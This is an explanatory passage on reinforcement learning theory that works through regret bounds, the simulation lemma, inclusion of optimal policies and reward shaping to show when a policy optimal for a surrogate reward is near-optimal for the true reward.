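# When a policy that is optimal for a surrogate reward is near-optimal for the true reward

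## What does it mean for a surrogate reward to be good enough?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent (usually a computer program) learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, computed by a rule the designer chooses. Designers rarely manage to write a rule that captures the task exactly, so they train the agent on something easier to write down or measure, such as a score with bonus points for partial progress, a neural network fitted to people's choices between pairs of outputs, or a reward compiled from a logical rule like "visit every target and never touch an obstacle". This stand-in is called a *surrogate reward*, or in many papers a proxy. The *true reward* is the one whose total the designer actually wants to be large.

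Training pushes the agent towards the policy, or rule of behaviour, that is best for the surrogate reward. Whether that policy is also best, or close to best, for the true reward depends on what "close" means and on how many policies the claim has to cover.

### What a policy earns

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, a model of an agent that acts step by step in surroundings that respond partly at random. As Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, set it out, it consists of:

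- a finite set of states and a finite set of actions;
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state when the agent takes action a in state s;
- a probability distribution over starting states;
- a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s;
- a discount factor γ, here a number below 1, which multiplies reward once for each step of delay.

A policy π assigns a probability to each action in each state. An agent that follows π through a sequence of states and actions collects the sum R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …. The return J_R(π) is the expected value of that sum.

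A small example illustrates most of the points below. There is one state, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the agent can take action a, b or c, with true rewards of 1, 0.95 and 0. Always taking a earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, always taking b earns 9.5, and always taking c earns 0.

One can also add up the return pair by pair instead of step by step. Let d_π(s, a) be the expected number of times that π takes action a in state s, where a visit at step t counts as γᵗ instead of 1. This is the policy's *occupancy measure*. Every visit to the same pair brings the same reward, apart from the discount that d_π already contains, so

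J_R(π) = Σ d_π(s, a) · R(s, a), with the sum over all state-action pairs.

In the example, always taking a gives discounted visit counts of (10, 0, 0). Tossing a coin between a and b at every step gives (5, 5, 0), for a return of 5 × 1 + 5 × 0.95 = 9.75.

The formula shows that, for a fixed policy, return is linear in the reward. Doubling every reward doubles the return, and the return from a sum of two rewards is the sum of the two returns. Now write R̂ for the surrogate and subtract:

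J_R̂(π) − J_R(π) = Σ d_π(s, a) · (R̂(s, a) − R(s, a)).

An error in the surrogate reward at a state-action pair therefore distorts a policy's score only in proportion to how much the policy visits that pair. Even a large error may do no harm if no policy that scores well under the surrogate visits the pair.

Karwowski and colleagues note that the occupancy measures of all policies form a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape whose corners come from deterministic policies, which take one fixed action in each state. For the one-state example, it is a triangle with corners (10, 0, 0), (0, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 10). Finding an optimal policy means maximizing a linear function over this shape, and a linear function always reaches its maximum at a corner (possibly at several). So a small change in the reward either leaves the best corner the same or makes a different corner best.

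All of this holds for a wrong reward in a fixed environment. It does not automatically apply to an agent with the right reward but a wrong model of the environment, because return is not linear in the transition probabilities, as *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) points out.

### Regret, and three claims that sound alike

The *true regret* of a policy is the best achievable true return minus the policy's own true return. In the example, it is 0 for always taking a, 0.5 for b and 10 for c. The *surrogate regret*, δ, is the same difference calculated with surrogate returns. A policy is *near-optimal* if its true regret is no larger than a tolerance the designer set in advance. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) defines near-optimality the same way.

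Researchers use different objectives to measure regret. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026), for instance, defines regret as the value lost by training a model on a surrogate instead of the true reward, where value includes a penalty for drifting from a starting model. The best policy by this measure may not have the highest return without the penalty.

With these terms, "the surrogate is good enough" can mean any of the following, from weakest to strongest:

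1. Some policy that is optimal for the surrogate is near-optimal for the true reward.
2. Every policy that is optimal for the surrogate is near-optimal for the true reward.
3. Every policy that is *nearly* optimal for the surrogate is near-optimal for the true reward.

The "some" version is almost useless by itself. If a surrogate gives zero reward for everything, every policy is optimal for it, including the best policy for the true reward. The claim therefore holds, but an agent trained on this surrogate has no reason to prefer a to c. The claim becomes useful only when something outside the reward determines which of the tied policies the agent follows. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) includes such a tie-breaking rule in its model because without one, "the policy that maximises the proxy" does not identify a unique policy.

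The "every" version does not depend on how ties are broken. Its strict form, with a tolerance of zero, is the *inclusion of optimal policies*, which means that every surrogate-optimal policy is also optimal for the true reward. Some truly optimal policies may be suboptimal for the surrogate, but this does no harm. Alur and colleagues, who study translations from logical specifications into rewards, require inclusion under every possible transition function. This is a much stronger requirement than inclusion in one known environment, and they impose it because whoever writes the reward does not yet know how the environment behaves.

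Training rarely reaches an exact optimum, though, and inclusion alone gives no useful bound on the true regret of a policy that is only near-optimal for the surrogate. Suppose the surrogate reward is 1 for a, 0 for b and 0.999 for c. Its only optimal policy is always to take a, so inclusion holds. But always taking c has a surrogate regret of 0.01 and a true regret of 10. An engineer who sees the surrogate score level off at 99.9 per cent of its maximum could therefore have a policy that gets no true reward.

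Alur and colleagues call a reduction robust if policies that are nearly optimal for the surrogate are also nearly optimal for the true objective. They treat this separately from the preservation of optimal policies, and they prove that no robust reduction of the kind they study turns a safety goal ("never enter a bad state") into discounted reward. Near-optimality does carry over in other settings. *Efficient Policy Learning from Surrogate-Loss Classification Reductions* (2020) proves that when an algorithm learns a policy by minimising a surrogate loss, the policy's true regret is at most its surrogate regret, provided that the class of policies fits the surrogate loss correctly. An engineer who stops training early can therefore still use the surrogate regret to bound the true regret.

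### Same optimum, or similar numbers

Most arguments that a surrogate reward is good enough take one of two forms. The first shows that the surrogate and the true reward have the same optimal policies, or at least that every policy optimal for the surrogate is also optimal for the true reward, however much the reward values differ. The second shows that the two rewards differ by at most ε at every state-action pair, a condition called *uniform closeness*, and concludes that a policy optimal for the surrogate achieves close to the best possible return under the true reward.

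For criteria based on optimal policies, the usual starting point is *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999). *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) later characterised the full set of changes to a reward that keep its optimal policies. For criteria based on how close the two rewards are, the standard result is that if they differ by at most ε everywhere, a policy optimal for the surrogate has true regret of at most 2ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor.

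Neither condition implies the other, as three surrogates for the one-state example show.

| Reward | a | b | c | Largest error (ε) | Best action | True return | True regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | a | 10 | 0 |
| Surrogate 1 | 100 | 95 | 0 | 99 | a | 10 | 0 |
| Surrogate 2 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0 | 0.03 | b | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Surrogate 3 | 1 | 0.95 | 1.1 | 1.1 | c | 0 | 10 |

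Surrogate 1 is the true reward multiplied by 100. Return is linear in reward, so every policy's return is also multiplied by 100 and the ranking of policies stays the same. But the distance between the two rewards is ε = 99, for which the closeness bound allows a loss of 1,980, even though the worst possible policy in this task loses only 10.

Surrogate 2, by contrast, is never wrong by more than 0.03, but its errors on a and b have opposite signs, which is enough to swap the top two actions. Inclusion fails, so no argument about shared optima applies. The closeness bound still holds, limiting the loss to 0.6, and the actual loss is 0.5. If the designer can tolerate a regret of 0.6, every policy optimal for Surrogate 2 is near-optimal for the true reward, even though none is optimal for it.

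Surrogate 3 assigns the true rewards to a and b but gives the highest reward to c, the worst action. The agent therefore chooses c and earns none of the available reward. Neither family protects against this. A designer who tested Surrogate 3 only on a and b would have measured an error of zero.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) uses two examples to show that the distance between two rewards can be a poor guide to whether they rank policies the same way. Multiplying a reward by a large positive constant preserves its ranking of all policies but can move it arbitrarily far from the original. If the constant is tiny instead, the scaled reward and its negative can be arbitrarily close, yet they rank every pair of policies in opposite order, except for ties.

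The closeness bound holds even for that last construction. If we shrink the true rewards in the example to 0.001, 0.00095 and 0, and use their negatives as the surrogate, the two rewards differ by at most 0.002 and the agent picks c. Its true regret is 0.01, which is within the bound of 0.04. But 0.01 is also the most true return any policy could earn in this task, so we can't judge whether that regret is small from the regret alone.

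### Near-optimal compared with what?

One remedy is to divide regret by the range between the best and the worst achievable return, as Skalse and colleagues do in stating their guarantees. Regret is then a fraction that doesn't depend on the units of reward. In the original example, always taking b has a regret of 0.05 and always taking c has a regret of 1, no matter how much the rewards are scaled up or down.

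However, the fraction depends on how bad the worst policy is. If we add a fourth action with a true reward of −100 to the example, the range grows from 10 to 1,010, and the normalised regret of always taking c falls from 1 to about 0.01. The agent still earns nothing, and its normalised regret is lower only because the range now includes a policy that nobody was going to use.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object to using either end of this scale as a reference point. A policy below the best case may still do a great deal of good, so regret against the best case does not separate a harmless shortfall from harm. The worst case is what a capable and malicious agent would bring about, whereas the usual worry about a misspecified reward is damage done as a by-product. They compare this damage to what happens when people cut down a rainforest.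 The people ruin the animals' habitat without setting out to hurt the animals, which would fare worse if the people were trying to hurt them.

The running example illustrates the objection about the best case. An agent that always takes b earns 9.5, so its regret is 0.5 whatever would have happened without it. If the process would have earned 2 with no agent, the agent improves the result by 7.5. But if people were already running the process well and would have earned 9.8, the agent makes the result worse by 0.3.

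Marklund and colleagues therefore add two reference values. The *baseline value* is the expected true return if the designer deploys no agent and the world carries on from its present state. Anything below it is detrimental. The baseline alone doesn't show how detrimental an outcome is, since a robot that knocks over a vase also falls below it. So they define an *orthogonal value*, which is the expected true return of a sequence of states that is statistically independent of the designer's preferences and has the simplest distribution, meaning the one that the shortest computer program can describe. The present state of the world is usually far better than such a sequence, because people have long arranged the world to their liking and still do, and because they evolved to like some of what was already there, such as the oxygen in the air.

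For any number η between 0 and 1, an agent's performance V is then *η-catastrophic* if

V ≤ η · (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) · (baseline value).

At η = 0 the condition covers anything no better than deploying no agent. At η = 1 the agent has eliminated the entire advantage that the present world and its expected future have over an arbitrary one. Values in between measure how much of that advantage the agent has eliminated. V is an average over the designer's uncertainty about the preferences, the environment and the resulting policy, so the definition applies to a way of building agents rather than to a single unlucky run. It makes sense only where the baseline value exceeds the orthogonal value. Marklund and colleagues expect this to hold in realistic cases but concede that one can contrive exceptions.

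They calculate both values for a 48 by 48 grid whose edges wrap around. One random cell is desirable and another is undesirable. Reward is close to 1 near the desirable cell and close to −1 near the undesirable one, and it fades with distance on a scale of about five cells. The starting position tends to be near the desirable cell, which represents past human effort. With no agent, the position moves one step closer to that cell with probability 0.8 at each time step and otherwise stays put, which represents continuing effort. With γ = 0.9, the baseline value is about 7.8. Staying at the starting position would yield 4.1 of this, and the other 3.7 comes from later improvement. The orthogonal value is exactly 0 because every cell has an expected reward of zero before the locations of the two special cells are known, so any path chosen independently of those locations also has an expected value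 of zero.

Performance on this grid is thus 0.5-catastrophic at 3.9 or below. Reward never exceeds 1, so no policy can earn more than 10. An agent that earns 8 may have a regret of nearly 2 but is still worth deploying. An agent that earns 7 does only one unit worse, but it has undone about a tenth of what people had achieved.

A drop from 7.8 to 0 on a grid is hardly a catastrophe in the ordinary sense, as the paper acknowledges. Its example of a catastrophe comes from the building game Minecraft, in a world of a billion cells and 440 types of block where a player has spent a long time constructing a city. A program only 12 symbols long (leaving out the parts common to all such programs) describes the uniform distribution over all arrangements of blocks, and an arrangement drawn from it will almost certainly contain no city. According to the paper, an equally short program is very unlikely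 to describe a good city, because it would have to specify features that people want. This part of the argument is informal, and it depends on the programming language, since one could invent a language in which the ideal city has the shortest description of all.

The definition replaces an earlier attempt by the same group. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues placed the threshold for catastrophe between two reference values: the value of the best policy chosen with no information about the task, and the value of competently maximising a reward unrelated to the task. They now regard reference values of the second kind as unsound, because the label "catastrophic" would then depend on non-obvious facts about what an agent with an arbitrary goal would do in a given environment.

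Most theorems about surrogate rewards still bound regret relative to the best achievable return. Such a bound also rules out harm if it is smaller than the margin by which the best achievable return exceeds the baseline, which is what the process would have earned without an agent. For Surrogate 2, the closeness bound on regret is 0.6. This rules out harm if the baseline is 2, where the margin is 8, but not if the baseline is 9.8, where the margin is 0.2.

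## How much return can be lost if the two rewards are close everywhere?

Surrogate 2 in the one-state example differs from the true reward by at most 0.03, so by the closeness bound, a policy that is optimal for it loses at most 0.6 of the true return. That bound is a special case of the *simulation lemma*, which bounds the difference between a policy's return in a model of a process and its return in the process itself. Kearns and Singh (2002) proved the original version in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*.

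### The simulation lemma

Kearns and Singh wanted an exploration algorithm that finds a near-optimal policy in an unknown Markov decision process within a number of steps they could bound in advance. To their knowledge, earlier guarantees for general processes held only as the number of steps went to infinity.

In their algorithm, E³ (short for Explicit Explore or Exploit), the agent starts by trying all actions about equally often in each state it visits. A state counts as known once the agent has tried every action there often enough to estimate the rewards and transition probabilities accurately. The agent then builds a model that keeps the known states and replaces all the others with a single dead end that gives zero reward. In this model it computes one policy with the highest return and a second with the highest chance of reaching the dead end. Kearns and Singh prove that either the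 first policy is nearly optimal in the real process, or the second has a good chance of soon reaching an unknown state.

The proof works only if returns in the model resemble returns in reality. The simulation lemma provides this. Suppose every reward and every single transition probability in the model is within α of its true value. Then every policy's return in the model is within ε of its true return, provided α is at most of the order of

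(ε / (N · T · G))²,

where N is the number of states, T is the number of steps after which discounting makes further reward negligible, and G is the largest return possible in T steps. The square comes from rare transitions. An error of α is large relative to a transition probability that is itself tiny, so the proof sets aside all paths that use a transition less likely than √α and shows that they contribute little.

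This formula was enough for Kearns and Singh, who only needed α to shrink polynomially, but it is far too strict to be a practical guide. With ten states, rewards up to 1, γ = 0.9 and a tolerance of 1, it requires an accuracy finer than one part in a million, before accounting for an unspecified constant.

Later versions measure the error of each next-state distribution as a whole. Let ε_R be the largest error in any reward, and let ε_T be the largest L1 distance between the true and modelled next-state distributions. The L1 distance adds up the absolute differences in probability over all next states, so it is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions with nothing in common. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then for every policy and every starting state

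|true value − model value| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γ·ε_T / (2(1 − γ)²).

*Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) gives the same bound with a general maximum reward R_max, which multiplies the transition term.

The usual proof bounds E, the largest value error at any state, by expanding the value one step. The immediate rewards differ by at most ε_R. The model also puts up to ε_T/2 of the probability on the wrong next states, and since no two states differ in value by more than 1/(1 − γ), this adds at most γ·ε_T/(2(1 − γ)). The remaining error is the value error at the next state, which is at most E and is discounted by γ. So E ≤ ε_R + γ·ε_T/(2(1 − γ)) + γE, and solving for E gives the bound.

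### When only the reward is wrong

An agent trained on a surrogate reward in its real environment has no transition error, so only the term ε/(1 − γ) is left. This case has a shorter proof. A policy's surrogate return differs from its true return by the sum of the reward errors over all state-action pairs, each weighted by the policy's discounted visits to that pair. Each error is at most ε in size, and the discounted visits add up to 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ) for every policy, so any policy's surrogate and true returns differ by at most ε/(1 − γ).

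To turn this into a bound on regret, let π* be a policy with the best true return and let π̂ be the trained policy, with surrogate regret δ. The true regret of π̂ is the sum of three quantities:

- J_R(π*) − J_R̂(π*), the amount by which the surrogate understates the return of π*. This is at most ε/(1 − γ).
- J_R̂(π*) − J_R̂(π̂), the lead of π* over π̂ in surrogate return. This is at most δ, because no policy beats π̂ by more than δ under the surrogate.
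- J_R̂(π̂) − J_R(π̂), the amount by which the surrogate overstates the return of π̂. This is at most ε/(1 − γ).

The surrogate returns cancel when we add these up, which leaves J_R(π*) − J_R(π̂). Therefore

true regret ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ) + δ.

For a policy that is exactly optimal for the surrogate, δ is 0 and the bound is 2ε/(1 − γ), however the agent breaks ties. If the policy is slightly suboptimal for the surrogate, the bound still holds with δ added, whereas inclusion of optimal policies covers only exactly optimal ones. The lecture notes *Approximate Planning* prove a more general bound for an agent that plans in any wrong model. In that bound, the model's largest error in any policy's return replaces ε/(1 − γ), and δ measures how far the planner's policy falls short of the best policy in the model.

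Bounds of this kind are older than the simulation lemma. *Policy Error Bounds for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Factored Linear Models* (Ávila Pires and Szepesvári, 2016) traces the first bound on the loss from planning in an approximate model to Whitt in 1978. The lecture notes *Model approximation* (2024) credit Müller (1997) with a family of bounds that reduce to 2ε/(1 − γ) when the transitions are exact.

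For Surrogate 2, always taking a has a true return of 10 and a surrogate return of 9.7, while always taking b has a true return of 9.5 and a surrogate return of 9.8. The surrogate understates the return of the best policy, a, by 0.3 and overstates the return of the chosen policy, b, by 0.3. The actual loss of 0.5 is the sum of these two errors and the difference in surrogate return between a and b, which is 9.7 − 9.8 = −0.1. The bound is 0.6 because it replaces that difference with 0.

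### The factor of 2

The factor of 2 in the bound is tight. Suppose two actions have true rewards of 2ε and 0, and the surrogate gives ε for both, so each error is exactly ε. Always taking the worse action is then optimal for the surrogate, but it loses 2ε of true reward at every step, or 2ε/(1 − γ) in total.

The loss can equal the bound only if the truly optimal policy ties with the chosen one in surrogate return, because any shortfall in its surrogate return lowers the maximum possible loss. Without a tie, the loss can still be almost as large. With γ = 0.9, suppose two actions have true rewards of 0.0599 and 0 and surrogate rewards of 0.0299 and 0.03, respectively. Neither error exceeds 0.03, but every surrogate-optimal policy takes the worse action, and the loss is 0.599 against a bound of 0.6.

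The bound halves if the surrogate errs in only one direction. Suppose it never understates a reward and never overstates one by more than ε. Then it can't understate the return of π*, so regret can come only from overstating the return of π̂, and the true regret of a surrogate-optimal policy is at most ε/(1 − γ). The same bound holds if the surrogate never overstates a reward and never understates one by more than ε, but the regret then comes from understating the return of π*.

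This bound follows from a slightly more general one. If every error R̂ − R lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u, the true regret is at most (u − l)/(1 − γ), which depends on the spread of the errors, not their size. For example, adding 0.03 to all three rewards in Surrogate 2 gives 1, 1.01 and 0.03. This raises every policy's surrogate return by 0.3, so the agent still picks b. The largest error doubles to 0.06, which doubles the ordinary bound to 1.2. But all the errors now lie between 0 and 0.06, so the general bound is still 0.6.

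### Patient agents

As γ approaches 1, distant rewards get more weight and the bound on regret grows. For ε = 0.03, the bound is 0.6 at γ = 0.9, 6 at γ = 0.99 and 60 at γ = 0.999.

How serious this is depends on how much return is available. In the one-state example, the best return grows at the same rate, from 10 to 100 to 1,000, and the actual loss from Surrogate 2 grows from 0.5 to 5 to 50. The loss therefore stays at 5 per cent of the best return, and the bound stays at 6 per cent. The same is true of tasks with a fixed number of steps H and no discounting, where the same-policy error is at most εH instead of ε/(1 − γ).

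A task with a one-off reward is more sensitive to small reward errors. Suppose an agent can either step to a goal, which gives a reward of 1 once and nothing afterwards, or wait for no reward. The surrogate gives the correct reward for the goal but adds 0.01 for every step of waiting. At γ = 0.9, waiting forever has a surrogate return of 0.1, so the agent goes to the goal. At γ = 0.999, waiting forever has a surrogate return of 10, so the agent never moves and loses the entire available return of 1. The ordinary bound on regret at this discount factor is 20, which guarantees nothing because no policy in this task can lose more than 1.

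A smaller γ makes the bound smaller, but the agent may still fail at its task. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, point out that a small loss of discounted return need not mean that the agent nearly succeeded. If the goal is 100 steps away and γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 for reaching it is worth only about 0.00003 at the start, so an agent that never gets there has almost no regret.

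### Errors in the environment model

The bound on lost return grows faster with the horizon when the transitions are also wrong, because the simulation lemma divides the transition error by (1 − γ)² instead of 1 − γ. Lobel and Parr (2024, *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*) show that much of this growth comes from the way the standard proof adds up errors.

The standard proof allows the model to add up to ε_T of error to the state distribution at every step, so its bound on the L1 distance between the real and modelled state distributions after t steps is t·ε_T. With ε_T = 0.1, the bound reaches 2 after 20 steps and then keeps growing, even though 2 is the largest possible L1 distance between two probability distributions, reached when they don't overlap.

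Lobel and Parr track the overlap instead. For each state, take the smaller of the two probabilities of being there, and add these up over all states. The overlap starts at 1, and at least a fraction 1 − ε_T/2 of it survives each step. In the example, at least 0.95²⁰, or 36 per cent, is therefore left after 20 steps. On the overlapping part the expected rewards differ by at most ε_R, and on the rest by at most 1, because rewards lie between 0 and 1. Summing over all steps gives

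|true value − model value| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2)).

They also show that a process with two states reaches this bound exactly. The agent always stays in the state where it starts, and earns a reward of 1 per step in one state and 0 in the other. The model lowers the reward of 1 to 1 − ε_R and adds a probability of ε_T/2 at each step that the agent moves from that state to the one with no reward. This added probability works like a lower discount factor. With γ = 0.9 and ε_T = 0.1, the effective discount factor in the model is 0.855.

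The table compares the bounds on a single policy's value error for rewards between 0 and 1.

| γ | Largest possible return | Reward error of 0.03 only | Transition error of 0.1 only, older bound | Transition error of 0.1 only, Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.3 | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 3 | 495 | 83.2 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 30 | 49,950 | 980.4 |

Suppose γ = 0.99 and a model misplaces at most 5 per cent of the probability at each step. The older bound then allows an error almost five times the largest possible return. The newer bound never exceeds that return, but the model can still misjudge a policy's return by 83 out of a possible 100. The two bounds nearly agree when the reward and transition errors are both small, because the older one is the best linear approximation to the newer one near zero error. If only the reward is wrong, both reduce to ε/(1 − γ), so Lobel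 and Parr's work doesn't change the bound for surrogate rewards.

Lobel and Parr bound the regret of a policy that is optimal in the model by doubling their bound on the value error, using the same argument as for rewards. They claim only that the value-error bound is tight. Doubling 83.2 gives 166, which is more than any policy can lose, so the regret bound can't be tight there.

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites the tightness result as a reason to train simulators on a different objective instead of looking for a sharper analysis of the same gap.

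When the main concern is the reward, it helps to keep reward error and transition error separate. *Approximate Planning* also gives a simplified bound, D/(1 − γ)², where D is the larger of the two errors. Applied to Surrogate 2 in the exact environment, this bound allows a value error of 3 instead of 0.3. *On Training in Imagination* (2026), which studies agents trained inside a learned model with deterministic transitions, keeps the terms separate. Its reward term is again ε/(1 − γ). Its transition term depends on how smooth the environment, the reward and the policy are, and the bound requires that small differences between two trajectories grow more slowly than discounting shrinks them.

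### Errors in a value function

Many reinforcement learning algorithms don't compare whole policies. They estimate the optimal value function V*, which gives the best achievable return from each state, and act greedily on the estimate, choosing the action with the highest immediate reward plus γ times the estimated value of the next state. Singh and Yee proved that if the estimate is within ε of V* at every state and the agent knows the rewards, the greedy policy loses at most

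2γε/(1 − γ).

This looks almost the same as the bound for surrogate rewards, but ε now measures an error in long-run value instead of in a single reward. To prove it, let L be the greedy policy's largest loss from any state. In the state where that loss occurs, the greedy action looked at least as good as the optimal one. The estimate of the next state's value was off by at most ε for each action, so choosing the greedy action loses at most 2γε. The loss from the next state on is at most L, which contributes at most γL after discounting. So L ≤ 2γε + γL, which gives the bound.

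This bound is tight if the value estimate can be arbitrary, although *Upper bounds on policy loss* (2023) calls it quite likely loose. Suppose that in one state the agent can either stay, for a reward of −2γε, or move, for a reward of 0, to a second state where every reward is 0. The optimal value is 0 in both states. Let the estimate be ε for the first state and −ε for the second. The estimated value of staying is then −2γε + γε = −γε, and the estimated value of leaving is also −γε. An agent that breaks this tie by staying loses 2γε at every step, so its total loss is exactly 2γε/(1 − γ).

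Singh and Yee extend their result to an agent whose rewards are also wrong, by at most α. The loss is then at most (2γε + 2α)/(1 − γ). For a surrogate reward, this bound can be much looser than the one from the direct argument. If the surrogate is within 0.03 of the true reward and γ is 0.9, the surrogate's optimal value function is within 0.3 of V*. With ε = 0.3 and α = 0.03, the formula gives a bound of 6, ten times the 0.6 from comparing whole policies.

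The difference arises because an arbitrary estimate of V* can lead the agent to a worse action at every step, as in the two-state example. A surrogate reward is more constrained because it determines the return of every policy, and each of those returns is within ε/(1 − γ) of the policy's true return.

Jamieson's *Sample Complexity with a Generative Model* describes the same penalty in learning from samples. If a learned model gives every policy's value to within ε, the best policy in the model is within 2ε of optimal. If we know only that the estimated optimal values are accurate to within ε, the standard argument gives a bound of 2ε/(1 − γ). Offsetting the extra factor takes 1/(1 − γ)² times as many samples, or 100 times as many at γ = 0.9. Jamieson adds that a sharper analysis of that learning method avoids the penalty.

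In practice nobody knows V*, so nobody can compute the error of an estimate directly. Singh and Yee suggest bounding it instead, by applying one more step of planning to the estimate and dividing the largest change at any state by 1 − γ. A designer with a surrogate reward has no comparable check, since computing ε requires the true reward at every state-action pair. Ávila Pires and Szepesvári also call the largest error anywhere a rather unforgiving measure. Most learning algorithms reduce an average error, and the largest error may shrink much more slowly.

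### When close enough means exactly optimal

Closeness can sometimes prove more than a small loss. A finite process has finitely many deterministic policies, so their true returns form a finite list. Let g be the gap between the best return on this list and the next lower one. If

2ε/(1 − γ) < g,

then every surrogate-optimal policy is truly optimal. A deterministic policy that is not truly optimal has a regret of at least g, but a surrogate-optimal policy has a regret of at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which is less. A surrogate-optimal policy that randomises has the same return as some mixture of deterministic surrogate-optimal policies, all of which are truly optimal, so it is optimal too.

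In the one-state example the best return is 10 and the next is 9.5, so g is 0.5. With γ = 0.9 the condition becomes 20ε < 0.5, or ε < 0.025. At ε = 0.025 a surrogate could give a and b the same reward, 0.975, and leave the agent indifferent between them. Surrogate 2 has an error of 0.03, just outside the safe range, and it changes the agent's choice.

The condition quickly becomes very strict in larger problems. Ten states with three actions each give 59,049 deterministic policies, and the best two may differ only in the action they take in a state the agent rarely reaches. Suppose the best policy has a discounted visit count of 0.001 for that state, and the second-best action there gives 0.05 less reward per visit and changes nothing else. Then g is at most 0.00005, and with γ = 0.9 the condition requires ε to be below 0.0000025. A designer with a larger error may still get a nearly optimal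 policy, which is enough for most purposes.

The gap condition is simpler when an agent makes a single choice between candidates. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) studies agents that predict how well each candidate will turn out and pick the one with the highest prediction. If every prediction is within ε of the candidate's true value, the agent loses at most 2ε. If the best candidate also leads the next by more than 2ε, the agent picks the best one. Neither result has a factor of 1/(1 − γ), because each prediction already covers everything that follows the choice.

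A long simulation can make the error bound depend on the horizon again, though. Suppose the agent simulates H steps, then scores the result on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper bounds the prediction error by the scoring error plus H times the simulation error per step, with the simulation term capped at 1. For 20 steps with 2 per cent of the probability misplaced at each step, that term is 0.4. Lobel and Parr's overlap argument would lower it to 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 0.33.

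Margins also matter when someone tampers with the reward on purpose. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2020) considers an attacker who can change each reward by a limited amount during learning and adapt the changes to what the agent has learned so far. The paper proves that if this amount is below a certain threshold, the agent still learns the truly optimal policy. An environment is harder to attack if the optimal action in every state has a much higher long-run value than the next-best one, so the paper recommends designing rewards that make this gap large.

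### Harmless differences that look large

If the two rewards are close everywhere, the loss is small, but it can also be small when they are far apart. Surrogate 1 is the true reward multiplied by 100, so it ranks every policy correctly, even though its error is almost 4,000 times the limit in the gap condition.

Multiplying a surrogate by a positive number, or adding the same constant to every reward, leaves its optimal policies unchanged, so we can make whichever of these adjustments brings it closest to the true reward before measuring ε. For Surrogate 1, dividing by 100 reduces the error to zero. But these adjustments don't remove every harmless difference. A surrogate might give a large bonus when the agent enters a room and subtract the equivalent amount, adjusted for discounting, when it leaves. The bonus and penalty cancel in the return, but the closeness bound uses the largest error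 at any single state-action pair, so it is still large.

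## When is every surrogate-optimal policy also truly optimal?

A surrogate can be far from the true reward at many individual steps and still satisfy *inclusion of optimal policies*, which in symbols is

Opt(R̂) ⊆ Opt(R),

where Opt(R) is the set of policies that are optimal for the reward R. The condition concerns only which policies come out on top, so it puts no limit on how much the reward values differ.

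Here a policy is optimal if it earns the highest possible return from every state, not just the starting state. Such a policy takes only optimal actions, those that maximise the immediate reward plus the discounted best return afterwards. Every surrogate-optimal policy is therefore truly optimal exactly when, in every state, each action that is optimal for the surrogate is also optimal for the true reward. This condition also covers an agent that is optimal only from its starting state, because its policy in states it never reaches doesn't affect its return.

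Several kinds of change to a reward guarantee inclusion. Some depend on the next state s′, so the reward is now R(s, a, s′) instead of R(s, a).

### Constants and multipliers

As with Surrogate 1, multiplying every reward by a positive number α preserves the ranking of policies. Adding a constant c to every reward also preserves it, because every policy's return rises by the same amount, c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ). University of Washington's *Homework 1* (2026) sets both facts as exercises and then combines them to show that a policy with regret ε under αR + c has regret ε/α under R, whatever c is.

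Adding a constant to the reward is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies only if the process never ends early, because the agent stops receiving the constant when the process ends. Suppose an agent can either wait for no reward or step to a goal, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the process. With γ = 0.9, we add 0.2 to the reward for every step the agent takes. Stepping to the goal now earns 1.2, but waiting forever earns 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2, so an agent that maximizes the new reward never goes to the goal.

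The multiplier must also be the same for every reward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that keeping individual rewards in the right order isn't enough. Suppose a safe action always gives 1, while a gamble gives 3 or 0 with equal probability. The gamble is better, averaging 1.5. A surrogate that lowers the 3 to 1.5 keeps all three outcomes in order, but the gamble then averages only 0.75, so the agent chooses the safe action.

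### Potential-based shaping

Designers often add extra rewards to guide an agent towards a goal that it would rarely reach by chance. This practice is known as *reward shaping*. Ng and colleagues found a form of shaping that never changes which policies are optimal. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each step. If the process can end, the end state must have a potential of 0.

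To see why this is safe, add up the shaping terms over the first n steps of any path s₀, s₁, s₂, …, with the usual discounting:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + γⁿ⁻¹(γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)).

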